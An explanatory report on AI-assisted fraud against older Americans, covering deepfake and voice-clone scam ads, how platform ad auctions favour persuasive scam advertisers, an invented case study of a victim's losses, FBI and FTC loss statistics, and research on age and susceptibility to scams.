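# AI-generated fraud against older adults and the incentives of advertising platforms

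## What is AI-generated fraud, and how does an advertisement lead to a loss?

AI-generated fraud is fraud in which software that generates text, speech, images or video produces some part of the deception, such as an advertisement, a voice on the telephone or the messages in a chat. People usually still carry out the rest of the fraud. Older adults (60 and over in FBI statistics, 65 and over in many studies) stand out among the victims more for the size of their losses than for their number. They report larger median losses than younger adults, according to *Consumer Protection* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Many of the frauds begin with an advertisement that a social network sold, approved and chose to show to the victim.

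### Scams, exploitation and authorised payments

A scam is a fraud that deceives the victim into handing over money or information. GAO describes a common sequence in which the scammer contacts the victim by text, telephone or social media, engages them with a story, and then asks for money for a false purpose. The engagement may last ten minutes if the story is a threat of arrest, or many months if it is a romance. The victim then pays through a payment app, by wire transfer, or with gift cards, cryptocurrency, cash or even precious metals.

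Elder financial exploitation is a wider term than fraud. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, defines it as the illegal or improper use of an older adult's funds, property or assets. This includes a son emptying his mother's account as well as a stranger scamming her by phone. FinCEN examined 155,415 reports that financial institutions filed in the year to June 2023. About 80% concerned scams by strangers or impostors, and about 20% concerned theft by someone the victim trusted. These shares reflect what the institutions found suspicious. Theft by a relative with everyday access to an account is presumably harder to notice, so the true share of theft may well be higher.

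Whether a victim gets the money back depends heavily on who initiated the payment. A payment is authorised if the victim makes it personally, even under deception. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect US consumers against unauthorised transfers, which someone else initiates without authority and from which the consumer gains nothing. GAO's *Payment Scams* (2024) gives the example of a victim who sends a scammer $1,000 for fictitious car repairs. Because the victim sent the money, the payment counts as authorised and the bank generally owes no refund. If the scammer had hacked into the account and taken the $1,000, the bank might have had to bear most of the loss.

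A customer's protection can depend on who enters the transfer. Suppose a customer reads a confirmation code aloud to a caller posing as a bank employee, and the caller uses it to empty the account. That transfer is unauthorised, according to CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Carelessness doesn't remove the protection, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits for a lost or stolen card or code. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss can owe at most $50. One who takes longer, but reports within 60 days of the bank's statement, can owe at most $500. After that, liability for further transfers has no cap. A customer who personally enters the transfer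 on the same caller's instructions may lose everything. Rust (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, a submission from the Consumer Federation of America, calls the protection for scam victims "at best thin".

### What the AI tools produce

A large language model is an AI system that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. From a few lines of instruction, it can write an advertisement, a plausible benefits website, or hours of patient replies to someone who is unsure which button to press. But a chat window on a scam site does not prove that the scam uses a language model. For *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, an October 2025 investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, researchers followed a Facebook advertisement for a fake Medicare spending card to a chat with "Emily from Benefit Journal". Emily told them they qualified no matter what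 they typed, which a fixed script could also have done.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. The software takes a recording, extracts the features that make the voice recognisable, and reads out any text in that voice. GAO describes calls from a supposed relative who needs money for an emergency and from a supposed executive who wants an urgent payment sent to a new account. In 2024, ProPublica also found AI audio in advertisements for non-existent "free cash" on the Facebook page of a weather forecaster, whose spokesperson said that hackers had locked him out. The page ran more than 300 such advertisements, and people who clicked reached a form that collected their details for sale to telemarketers.

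A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. In one example collected by the Tech Transparency Project, the makers took real footage of President Trump's April 2025 speech on tariffs and replaced his words so that he seemed to promise every American $5,000. The advertiser paid between $2,500 and $3,000 to run the video on Facebook and Instagram, aimed it at people over 65 in more than 20 states, and reached an estimated audience of over a million. People tend to believe what they see, and according to a Department of Homeland Security report cited by GAO, even an unconvincing deepfake can mislead them.

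### How a platform sells attention

Meta's Facebook and Instagram are free to use, and most of the company's revenue comes from advertising. Ad sales are largely automated. An advertiser opens an account and, for some kinds of advertising, must first prove their identity. For example, Meta asks political advertisers in the US for an official ID and a US mailing address. The advertiser then submits the advertisement and sets an objective, a target audience, a budget and a bid, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025). (Four of the paper's five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time.) The platform checks, mostly with software, whether the advertisement follows its rules.

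*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) distinguishes an impression, which is one view of an advertisement, from a click and from a conversion, which is a further action on the advertiser's website. An advertiser can choose any of these as its objective. Meta also lets advertisers choose which event they pay for, according to *Bidding*, part of its technical documentation. A scammer who wants telephone numbers can therefore ask the platform to find people who fill in forms, just as an insurance company would.

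Each time a space for an advertisement comes up on a user's screen, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want that user. The highest bid does not necessarily win. In the textbook version, which comes from search engines, the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a response and ranks the results. Three imaginary advertisers might compete for the attention of a woman of 70:

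| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted clicks per 1,000 views | Score (bid × clicks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing-aid shop | $2.00 | 10 | $20 |
| Coach-tour company | $1.00 | 15 | $15 |
| Fake benefits card | $1.00 | 30 | $30 |

The fake benefits card wins with half the hearing-aid shop's bid. According to *Algorithmic Methods for Sponsored Search Advertising* (2008), the winner pays the minimum bid that would have secured the position. Here, that is the shop's score of $20 divided by the scammer's 30 predicted clicks, or about 67 cents a click. If the scammer finds a more tempting video and the prediction rises to 40 clicks, the price falls to 50 cents. The scammer pays less per click for a more persuasive advertisement, and the calculation does not consider whether the benefits card exists.

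In the same example, the platform earns $20 per thousand views with the scammer bidding. Without the scammer, the hearing-aid shop would win and pay $1.50 a click, or $15 per thousand views. The platform therefore gains $5 per thousand views by letting the scammer in.

Unlike the textbook auction, Meta's ranking also includes a measure of ad quality based on users' past feedback and the ad's content, as Burtch and colleagues explain. Before the bidding, Meta also estimates how likely an advertiser is to be a fraudster, and it makes some suspects pay more to win, according to internal documents that Reuters described in November 2025 (republished by The Pulitzer Prizes).

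An advertiser's budget rarely covers everyone in the target audience, so the platform also decides who within it sees the advertisement. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) calls this ad delivery optimisation and notes that the choice serves the platform's aims, such as keeping users on the site, as well as the advertiser's. Corpus and Koenecke cite an earlier audit in which Facebook delivered bodybuilding advertisements to an audience that was more than 80% male. An advertiser who names no age group may still reach an older audience if older people are more likely to respond or cheaper to reach.

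Many scams on social networks involve no advertisement. Meta's staff call these scams "organic" when they arrive through free listings, fake profiles or hijacked accounts. Scam advertisements differ because the platform has taken money to run them.

### An invented case

The person who buys a scam advertisement is often separate from the person who takes the victim's savings. *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 1.9-terabyte data leak from two groups of scam call centres. It describes independent marketers who collect people's details through fake celebrity endorsements and earn a fee for each person who goes on to deposit money. One of the groups paid such marketers at least $11 million in twelve months, according to Qurium (2025), a non-profit that analysed the leak.

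The following case is invented. Its opening resembles the benefits advertisements that the Tech Transparency Project documented, which it could trace only as far as a telephone number. The later steps resemble the call centres in Qurium's *The Milking*, which sold fake investments and turned away US citizens, probably for fear of lawsuits. Real victims have gone through every stage from advertisement to loss. Stocks and colleagues mention an Australian who saw a deepfake interview with Elon Musk on social media, filled in a form, was assigned an "account manager" and lost $80,000.

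Ruth is 74, widowed, and lives in Ohio. Before she sees the advertisement, a marketer types a script into a video generator and gets back a clip of the president announcing a $5,000 "senior relief card". The AI developer could have stopped the fraud at this stage by blocking imitations of public figures, but that safeguard is much weaker if the marketer can download the model and alter it.

The marketer opens an advertising account in the name of a health newsletter, uploads the clip and selects people over 65 as the audience. The platform can catch the fraud when the account opens, when its software reviews the clip and the page it links to, or when the first complaints come in. If it misses the fraud each time, Section 230, a 1996 US law, protects it from most claims over content that others supply. The advertisement passes review, wins its auctions and appears on Ruth's phone one evening.

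Ruth clicks on the advertisement, and a page with a countdown clock asks for her name, age and telephone number. A button opens a conversation in a messaging app, where a chatbot using the name Claire answers her questions for twenty minutes and tells her that she qualifies. The company that runs the app could have closed Claire's account after earlier complaints. Sometimes the same company also sold the advertisement. Meta, for example, sells advertisements and owns WhatsApp. The chatbot says an adviser will call, and the next morning Ruth's phone shows a Washington number. The call comes from abroad with a falsified caller ID, known as spoofing, and her telecom firm could have blocked it or marked it as suspect.

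The adviser, Daniel, is human, and the agents in the leaked recordings were too. They rang new registrants within a day, often within minutes, asked about age, job and salary, and pressed for a first deposit of $250. About one registrant in 14 paid it. Daniel tells Ruth that her card is in the post and that cardholders may also join a protected savings scheme. She sends $250 through a payment app. For five weeks he rings most days, asks after her grandchildren and shows her a web page where her $250 has become $410. He also has her install remote-access software so that he can help with the website, and through it he sees how much she has in the bank.

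Ruth's daughter could have ended the fraud at any point in those weeks if Ruth had mentioned the card, but Daniel had asked Ruth to keep it a surprise.

Then he needs $18,000 by Friday, before the scheme closes. When Ruth enters the transfer, her bank displays a warning and asks whether she knows the recipient. She thinks she does. Her bank could have delayed the payment and called her, and the receiving bank could have noticed a new account that takes in large sums and sends them abroad within the hour. These interventions seem to help. In a 2019 survey of people who had reported scams, cited by GAO, 51% of victims avoided losing money when a third party stepped in. However, the survey was not an experiment, and outsiders may step in more often when the victim already has doubts. Banks told GAO that customers whose payments they refuse may move to a competitor.

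Ruth presses "confirm" herself. Qurium found that the agents in the leak worked in the same way. They watched the victim's screen, but the victim always made the transfer. Because Ruth made the payment, it counts as authorised, and her bank generally owes her nothing. If Daniel had instead watched her type her password and later sent the $18,000 himself, she would have been liable for at most $50, provided she reported it promptly.

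A month later Ruth tries to withdraw the money, and Daniel says she must first pay $2,700 in tax. This time she asks her daughter, who stops the second payment. The first is almost certainly gone, since victims in the leaked accounts got back about 2% of what they had deposited. In the spring a man rings, claiming to be from an agency that has traced Ruth's savings and can release them for a fee. The call centres whose records leaked also had a department that made such calls.

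## How much do older adults lose, and how much of it involves AI or advertising?

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.75 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026. Complaints that mention AI account for under 5% of that money. Both figures cover only losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and most victims never report to any authority. The share of losses that began with a paid advertisement is harder to determine, because federal reports group advertisements on social networks with ordinary posts and private messages.

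### What older adults report to the FBI

IC3 received 201,266 complaints from people aged 60 and over in 2025, up 37% from the 147,127 recorded in the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*. Their losses rose 59%, from $4.885 billion in 2024. Some press accounts confuse the two growth rates, such as HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, which gives 37% as the growth in losses.

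The average loss per complaint rose by 16%, from about $33,200 in 2024 to $38,500 in 2025, when total losses are divided by all complaints in both years. The FBI's published averages, $83,000 for 2024 and $38,500 for 2025, are not comparable because only the 2025 figure is calculated this way. The 2024 figure must use a smaller number of complaints, presumably only those that reported a loss.

| Type of crime (victims 60+) | Complaints, 2025 | Losses, 2025 | Loss per complaint | Growth in losses since 2024 |
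|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 16,926 | $3,519m | $208,000 | 92% |
| Tech or customer support | 21,333 | $1,041m | $49,000 | 6% |
| Romance and other false relationships | 10,188 | $584m | $57,000 | 50% |
| Business email compromise | 4,566 | $568m | $124,000 | 48% |
| Government impersonation | 8,628 | $413m | $48,000 | 99% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 48,064 | $77m | $1,600 | 281% |
| All types, including others | 201,266 | $7,748m | $38,500 | 59% |

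Fake investments accounted for 45% of the money lost and 59% of the year's increase. The number of complaints is a poor guide to the harm because phishing, in which a message claiming to be from a company asks for passwords or personal details, accounted for nearly half of the increase in complaints but only 1% of the losses.

The $7.7 billion includes more than older individuals' scam losses. In business email compromise, criminals hijack or imitate an email account to redirect a payment, and a complainant over 60 may be reporting on behalf of a company. The total also includes some crimes that don't require deceiving the victim, such as data breaches.

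People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints to IC3 and reported 37% of all losses. However, about a fifth of complaints give no age. Among those that do, people 60 and over account for about 25% of complaints and 46% of losses.

### The share that mentions AI

The FBI published figures for AI for the first time in this report, so there is no trend yet. Across all ages, 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million referred to AI. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these, or 1.6% of all their complaints, and lost $352 million, or 4.5% of their total losses.

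A complaint gets the AI label if it mentions AI, even if nobody has confirmed that the scammer used it. The label can therefore include scams that didn't involve AI and miss some that did.

The AI label misses every case in which the victim did not notice the AI or did not think it worth mentioning. If a language model wrote Claire's messages to Ruth, Ruth would have no reason to say so, and her $18,250 would count as an ordinary investment loss. The label also becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type, so the subject comes up late, if at all. The FBI notes that AI-related investment losses were $632 million out of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers were still working without AI.

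The label can also cover too much. A victim may suspect a deepfake when the video was real footage with a misleading caption. A fake trading site that advertises an "AI trading robot" would presumably get the label too, even if the scheme used no AI. The FBI also counts the complaint's entire loss, however small AI's part in it. If a deepfake advertisement drew someone in and a human caller then spent two months extracting $200,000, all $200,000 would count as AI-related.

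Older complainants who mentioned AI lost $112,000 on average, three times the average for their age group. This doesn't show that AI triples losses, because about 70% of AI-related losses across all ages came from investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI. The average investment complaint that mentioned AI involved $145,000, compared with $118,000 for investment complaints in general. By contrast, the FBI puts losses from "distress" calls from supposed relatives, some using cloned voices, at just over $5 million in total.

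The count is also rough. The FBI's breakdown of AI complaints by crime type adds up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, well short of the headline totals. The 4.5% is best read as the share of losses in which somebody mentioned AI. The share in which AI helped the scammer could be several times larger, but these data can't show how much larger.

### The losses nobody reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, runs a separate complaint database called Consumer Sentinel. Older adults who filed complaints there reported losing $3 billion in 2025, up from $600 million in 2020, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026). Adding the $3 billion to the FBI's $7.7 billion would count some losses twice, since a victim can complain to both agencies.

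In 2025, the 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money lost, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). The median loss in 2024 was only $900, or $1,650 for people aged 80 and over. Older adults were less likely than younger ones to report losing money.

To estimate what goes unreported, the FTC (2025) starts from research on how many victims complain. Anderson (2021) analysed several FTC surveys and found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. Most of those victims had lost little. Raval (2020) searched Consumer Sentinel for people listed in the customer records of nine companies that the FTC had pursued. In cases with average losses under $1,000, 2.0% of the customers had complained, compared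 with 6.7% in cases with larger average losses.

If 2% of losses reach the database, each reported dollar stands for $50. At 6.7% it stands for about $15. The FTC applied these rates to the reported losses for 2024, with one crucial variation for large losses. Its calculation for older adults works out roughly as follows:

| Size of loss | Reported losses | Share assumed reported: low estimate | Result | Share assumed reported: high estimate | Result |
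|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.03bn | 2% | $1.7bn | 2% | $1.7bn |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.2bn | 6.7% | $3.3bn | 6.7% | $3.3bn |
| $10,000 or more | $5.1bn | 100% | $5.1bn | 6.7% | $76bn |
| Total | $5.3bn | | $10.1bn | | $81.5bn |

(The high column falls slightly short of the FTC's total because of rounding. The reported losses exceed the $2.4 billion that the FTC gives elsewhere for 2024 because they include some FBI data and a share of the complaints that gave no age.)

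The whole difference between $10 billion and $81.5 billion comes from the bottom row, which covers losses of $10,000 or more. Nobody knows how many of these victims report their losses, and none of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that high. The low estimate assumes, surely wrongly, that all of them do. The high estimate assumes that someone who lost their retirement savings is no more likely to report it than someone who lost $1,500. If half of these victims reported, the same calculation would give about $15 billion, and if a quarter did, about $25 billion.

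For 2025, the FTC's range is $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion, according to Novak. (Inland News Today gives the lower figure as $13.3 billion.)

Relatives report some of the largest losses. Someone other than the victim filed about 16% of the 2024 reports for victims aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. Victims who live alone and tell nobody are presumably missing from the data more often, although the FTC does not measure this directly.

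The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (July 2026) uses a simpler method to estimate losses across all ages. It scales up the $20.9 billion reported to the FBI using a Bureau of Justice Statistics survey in which, the Federation says, six online crimes went unreported for every one reported. The result is $148.2 billion, about 7.1 times the reported figure. Applying the same multiplier to the $7.7 billion reported by older adults would give about $55 billion, near the middle of the FTC's range for 2025.

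Applying one multiplier to every loss assumes that victims who didn't complain lost as much on average as those who did. If people are more likely to report large losses, as Raval's results suggest, the estimate is too high. The multiplier is also applied to the $3 billion that IC3 recorded for business email compromise, though a survey of individuals is weak evidence of how often companies complain. In *Michigan consumers impacted by $119B in online scam losses*, Blair quotes the Federation's Ben Winters as saying that 14% of fraud victims report to "authorities". That would include local police, so the share who complain to the FBI's website is probably smaller, which would make the estimate too low.

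The Federation also says AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which is the FBI's $893 million times the same multiplier. The complaints behind that $893 million are already counted in the FBI's total under investment fraud and other crime types, so the $6.3 billion is already part of the $148 billion. The figure also has every weakness of the AI label.

A survey can avoid the reporting problem by asking people directly. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance surveyed more than 5,100 adults and estimated that 15 million Americans lost about $68 billion in 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans Lost $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026). That is less than half the Federation's figure, and it also covers all ages. Rare, large losses can distort survey estimates. Each respondent represents roughly 50,000 adults, so one who had lost $500,000 would add about $25 billion to the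 total unless the researchers capped such answers.

GAO has recommended that federal agencies develop a government-wide estimate and a common definition of scams. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

### How much begins on a platform

Older adults reported losing more money in 2024 to frauds that started on social media than to frauds that started any other way, according to the FTC. Those losses had grown almost ninefold since 2020. People aged 80 and over, however, reported losing far more to frauds that started with a phone call than to those that started on social media. Among older adults as a whole, the median loss was $2,210 for phone fraud and $650 for social media fraud.

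The trend seems to have continued. Older adults lost $1.06 billion to investment scams, up 42%, according to the FTC's 2025 data as reported in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). These scams often began with contact on social media.

Only some of the money older adults lost through social media in 2024 went to scams that began with an advertisement. Romance scams accounted for 28% of the losses and usually start with a message from a fake profile, which costs the scammer nothing to send. Online shopping scams were the most common type, at 31% of reports, and probably start with an advertisement more often. Investment scams accounted for 51% of the losses and can start with a message or an advertisement. The FBI says cryptocurrency investment scams usually start through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps.

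Meta's apps and sites were "involved" in one in three successful US scams, according to a staff estimate in a May 2025 presentation that Reuters described that November. The estimate covers victims of any age and apparently counts the number of scams rather than the money lost, so a $40 pair of shoes that never arrives counts the same as a lost pension. "Involved" could also include scams that began elsewhere, such as a fraud that started with a text message and moved to WhatsApp.

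Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has linked Meta to 54% of the money lost to payment scams in the UK in 2023, according to the same Reuters report. This figure again covers people of all ages. It isn't directly comparable to the American figure of one third, which is a share of cases, because shares of losses and shares of cases can differ enormously, as the FBI's phishing figures show. Neither figure isolates paid advertising.

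The documents that Reuters saw give a rough split between paid and unpaid scams. Meta's staff estimated in 2024 that users saw about 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, on top of 22 billion unpaid, or "organic", scam attempts. By that count, advertisements made up about 40% of the scam attempts users saw. Their share of successful scams may differ, because the daily counts include people who scrolled past, and it seems doubtful that an advertisement and a personal message are equally likely to succeed. If they were, advertisements would account for 40% of the third of successful US scams linked to Meta, or about one successful US scam in eight.

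Even a careful victim may struggle to say where a scam began. Ruth saw an advertisement, chatted with Claire in a messaging app and then took a call from Daniel. The FTC classifies a fraud by how the victim says they first learned of it. If Ruth remembers the advertisement, her $18,250 counts as a social media loss, but if she thinks the scam began with Daniel's call, it counts as phone fraud.

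## Are older adults easier to defraud, and why?

Nobody has shown convincingly that older people as a group fall for scams more often than younger people, but older victims lose more money. Some older people also seem to become easier to deceive as their memory and judgement decline, sometimes before a doctor would diagnose dementia.

### Do scams succeed more often with older people?

Much of the belief that older adults are easier to defraud comes from news reports. An article in the bulletin of AARP, the American membership organisation for older people, said that over-65s made up an eighth of the population but as many as a third of consumer fraud victims. Later research papers often relied on such reports, according to *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (2022), a systematic review.

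In *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence*, Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014) reviewed the evidence on how common consumer fraud is and found no clear sign that it was more common among older people. Across all types of fraud combined, it even seemed less common, though they thought the methods too weak to support either conclusion. They objected that psychologists often infer that older people must be defrauded more because they do worse in laboratory tests. Older people also have more experience, shop differently and take different risks, which may protect them. An editorial by Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), *Age differences in trust and fraud*, still found no consensus.

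Among people who report fraud to the FTC, younger adults are more likely to have lost money, but older adults report larger losses. According to AARP, the median loss in 2024 was $1,000 for people in their 70s and about $417 for people in their 20s. Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* charts FTC data that show a sharper contrast in Illinois in 2025. Of the people aged 19 and under who filed a fraud report, 41.5% had lost money, and their median loss was $129. Among those aged 80 and over, 16.0% had lost money, and their median loss was $1,500.

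The Illinois percentages are a poor measure of who is easier to fool, because they cover only people who filed a report. An 85-year-old who hangs up on a fake Medicare caller and reports the number is counted as someone who lost nothing, while a student who ignores a fake job offer probably tells nobody and so isn't counted. If older people are more likely to report failed attempts, their loss rate will look low however vulnerable they are.

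The comparison also changes with the type of scam, so an average across all scams can hide large differences in both directions. According to the FTC, people aged 60 and over were five times more likely than younger people to report losing money to a tech support scam in 2024. These scams typically use a pop-up or online advertisement to persuade someone to call a number that supposedly belongs to a company such as Microsoft.

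Surveys can reach victims who never complain. *Prevalence of Elder Financial Fraud and Scams in the United States* (Burnes, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) combined twelve surveys of 41,711 older Americans and estimated that 5.4% experience a fraud or scam each year. Surveys that asked one general question found a rate of 3.6%, while those that described specific kinds of fraud found 7.1%. Because wording alone can double the rate, comparing older people in one survey with younger people in another is almost useless. The analysis included no younger people, and its estimate applies to older adults who live in the community without cognitive impairment.

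Fraud against older adults seems to be growing. In the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, the share of respondents who reported fraud rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022 (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026, *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*). The analysis covers only older people, so fraud may have doubled among younger people too.

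Vulnerability to fraud may not rise or fall steadily with age. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2020) calls the relationship uncertain and cites research suggesting that people at both ends of the age range may be more vulnerable, partly because the young and the old are less likely to make sound financial decisions. If that is right, a study comparing students with pensioners could find no difference even though both groups are more vulnerable than middle-aged people.

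### Simulated phishing

Instead of using surveys, some researchers send people a harmless scam and record what they do. Spear-phishing emails are phishing emails tailored to the recipient. In *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*, Lin, Ebner and colleagues (2019) sent 100 younger and 58 older internet users one simulated phishing email a day for 21 days. The participants did not know that the emails came from the researchers. The younger group were 18 to 37 and the older group 62 to 89, according to a poster about the same experiment, *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*, by Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues.

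One email told the recipient about a parking violation and offered a link for details and payment, according to TED's *Why we fall for phishing emails and how we can protect ourselves*. Anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless page, and a plugin in their browser recorded the click. Over the three weeks, 43% of participants clicked at least once and 11.9% more than once, so most of those who clicked did so on only one of the 21 days.

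Older women were the most susceptible group, but only about 25 of the 58 older participants were women, so a few unusually trusting ones could have moved the result. The change over time may be more informative. Younger users clicked less as the study went on, while older users clicked at much the same rate throughout. When participants rated on the last day how likely they would be to fall for a similar set of emails, older users underestimated their own susceptibility more than younger users did.

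A later experiment from the same research group found a clearer age effect. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (2024) tested 182 people aged 18 to 90 by sending them simulated phishing emails in daily life and having them judge emails as safe or suspicious in a laboratory. Older participants did worse on both tests. The effect was stronger in older people who had both weaker working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. People who did badly on the laboratory test also tended to click more in daily life, which suggests that such tests reflect vulnerability outside the laboratory.

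*Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) found no such gap. The study showed 24 emails, half of them scams, to 106 students and 108 older adults, and the two groups were equally good at telling which were scams. After a short lesson on the warning signs, both groups called more emails scams but were no better at distinguishing them from real ones. The two studies may have reached different results because they recruited different kinds of participants. The older adults in the 2026 study, whose average age was about 70, came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, so they were presumably comfortable with the internet. The 2024 study recruited through university registries, senior citizen facilities and word of mouth.

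The effect of age may also depend on the stage of a phishing attack. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* cites research finding that younger users are more susceptible at early stages, such as opening the email, and older users at later ones, such as visiting the fake site. A study that counts only opened emails could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that counts visits to the site. None of these experiments measured financial losses, and someone who clicks on a message about a parking fine would not necessarily transfer $18,000.

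### A fake government agency

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and had a person phone the participants. The participants were 644 people in the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area. Their average age was 85.6, and about one in eight had dementia.

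In October and November 2021, the researchers sent each person two letters and tried to phone them twice. They also emailed the 223 people who had a valid email address on file. Every message said that someone had noticed unusual activity on the person's file, which could affect their Social Security and Medicare benefits, and that they needed to confirm whether it was authorised. On calls, the agent then asked for personal information.

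Most people (441, or 68.5%) neither answered the phone nor called the number in the letter. Another 97 (15.1%) spoke to the agent but showed scepticism, for example by asking what the agency was or refusing to give information. The remaining 106 (16.4%) went along with the agent. Nearly three-quarters of them gave personal information, and close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

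The 16.4% figure overstates how careful the participants were, because it is a share of all of them, including the 441 who never heard the agent's story. Those people may have been screening their calls or may just have been unavailable. Among the 203 people who did speak to the agent, 52% complied. The rate was higher among the 17 who rang the number themselves, 12 of whom complied.

The published counts also show how dementia affected each stage:

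| | Never spoke to the agent | Spoke and was sceptical | Spoke and complied | Complied, as share of everyone | Complied, as share of those who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dementia | 63 | 4 | 15 | 18% | 79% |
| Without dementia | 378 | 93 | 91 | 16% | 49% |

Dementia made little difference to the overall rate of compliance. People with dementia were less likely to answer the phone, which protected them, but those who did answer rarely questioned the agent. Only 19 people with dementia spoke to the agent, so the 79% figure is rough. Even so, if someone with dementia hasn't been defrauded yet, a relative could easily credit their good judgement when in fact no scammer has reached them.

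Most people who complied had no dementia. The main differences were that they knew less about scams than the sceptics and scored lower on financial literacy, answering 73% of questions correctly against 80%. Yu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in age, income, loneliness or general trust in other people. When they excluded everyone with dementia, the difference in scam awareness remained, but the difference in financial literacy was no longer statistically significant.

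The researchers think a real scammer would get more people to comply, since they used an unknown agency and their agent applied no pressure. That seems likely for the phone call itself. But participants could count as complying if they just listened without objecting and confirmed that they had not changed their account. Complying did not involve paying anyone, and many people who go along with a first call would presumably stop when the caller asked for money. The participants were mostly White and had 16 years of education on average. Because they were all old, the experiment can't show whether 40-year-olds would have been more suspicious.

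### Cognitive decline before dementia

The Rush project also produced much of the evidence on milder decline. In a 2012 study, Boyle and colleagues found that participants without dementia whose cognition had declined faster made poorer financial and health decisions and were more susceptible to scams. Banks and relatives can miss this decline because they usually look for obvious confusion. A person can still hold a normal conversation, pay the bills and pass a short memory test while becoming worse at noticing that an investment adviser has avoided a question.

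Low scam awareness can be an early sign of cognitive decline. The review *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* describes a six-year study, also by Boyle and colleagues, in which older people with low scam awareness were more likely to develop cognitive impairment later. The researchers measured awareness with a short questionnaire. According to Alberts and colleagues, respondents rate, for example, how much they agree that they answer every call, including calls from strangers.

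The most likely explanation is that the brain changes that lead to dementia affect social and financial judgement before they affect the abilities that standard tests measure. The study does not show that scams cause dementia, and the questionnaire cannot diagnose it, since many healthy people also answer every call.

Credit records show a similar early signal. A 2021 study by Nicholas and colleagues compared Medicare beneficiaries who lived alone and later received a dementia diagnosis with similar people who did not. Six years before diagnosis, the first group was already missing slightly more payments (7.7% against 7.3%). A missed credit card payment is very weak evidence about any one person, although a bank with millions of customers might find the pattern useful. A missed payment may also come from forgetting a date, whereas someone can believe a scammer without any lapse of memory.

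In a 2015 article, the physician Mark Lachs and the neuropsychologist Duke Han proposed the term "age-associated financial vulnerability" for a problem that may come before dementia or occur without it. The term describes a pattern of financial behaviour that puts an older person at substantial risk of losing enough to change their quality of life, and that is inconsistent with how they handled money when younger. The second condition separates a change in the person from a lifelong habit. If Ruth, the widow in the invented case, had spent fifty years refusing to buy anything over the phone, her payments to Daniel would fit the definition. It would exclude a man who had bought speculative shares since he was 25 and lost his savings on another at 75.

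The definition is hard to apply because a doctor rarely knows how a patient handled money at 40, and a change may have an ordinary cause, such as managing the accounts for the first time after a spouse dies. The term also describes vulnerability without explaining it. Lachs and Han considered changes in the brain, physical illness and social circumstances as possible contributors, and these need different remedies.

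Leguizamon and colleagues tested whether vulnerability comes before fraud, using a 2018 questionnaire about how financially vulnerable people felt. Higher scores were associated with 1.62 times the odds of reporting fraud in 2022. Because the questionnaire came first, this is stronger evidence than a survey that asks about everything at once. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) reports one such survey of 151 Canadians aged 60 to 90. Fraud victims rated their own cognitive abilities lower, but some may have lost confidence because they had been defrauded.

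### Trust and untrustworthy faces

Older people may also be slower to suspect a stranger. In a 2012 study by Castle and colleagues, *Neural and behavioral bases of age differences in perceptions of trust*, older and younger adults rated photographs of faces. Both groups rated trustworthy-looking faces similarly, but older adults rated untrustworthy-looking faces as significantly more trustworthy and approachable than younger adults did.

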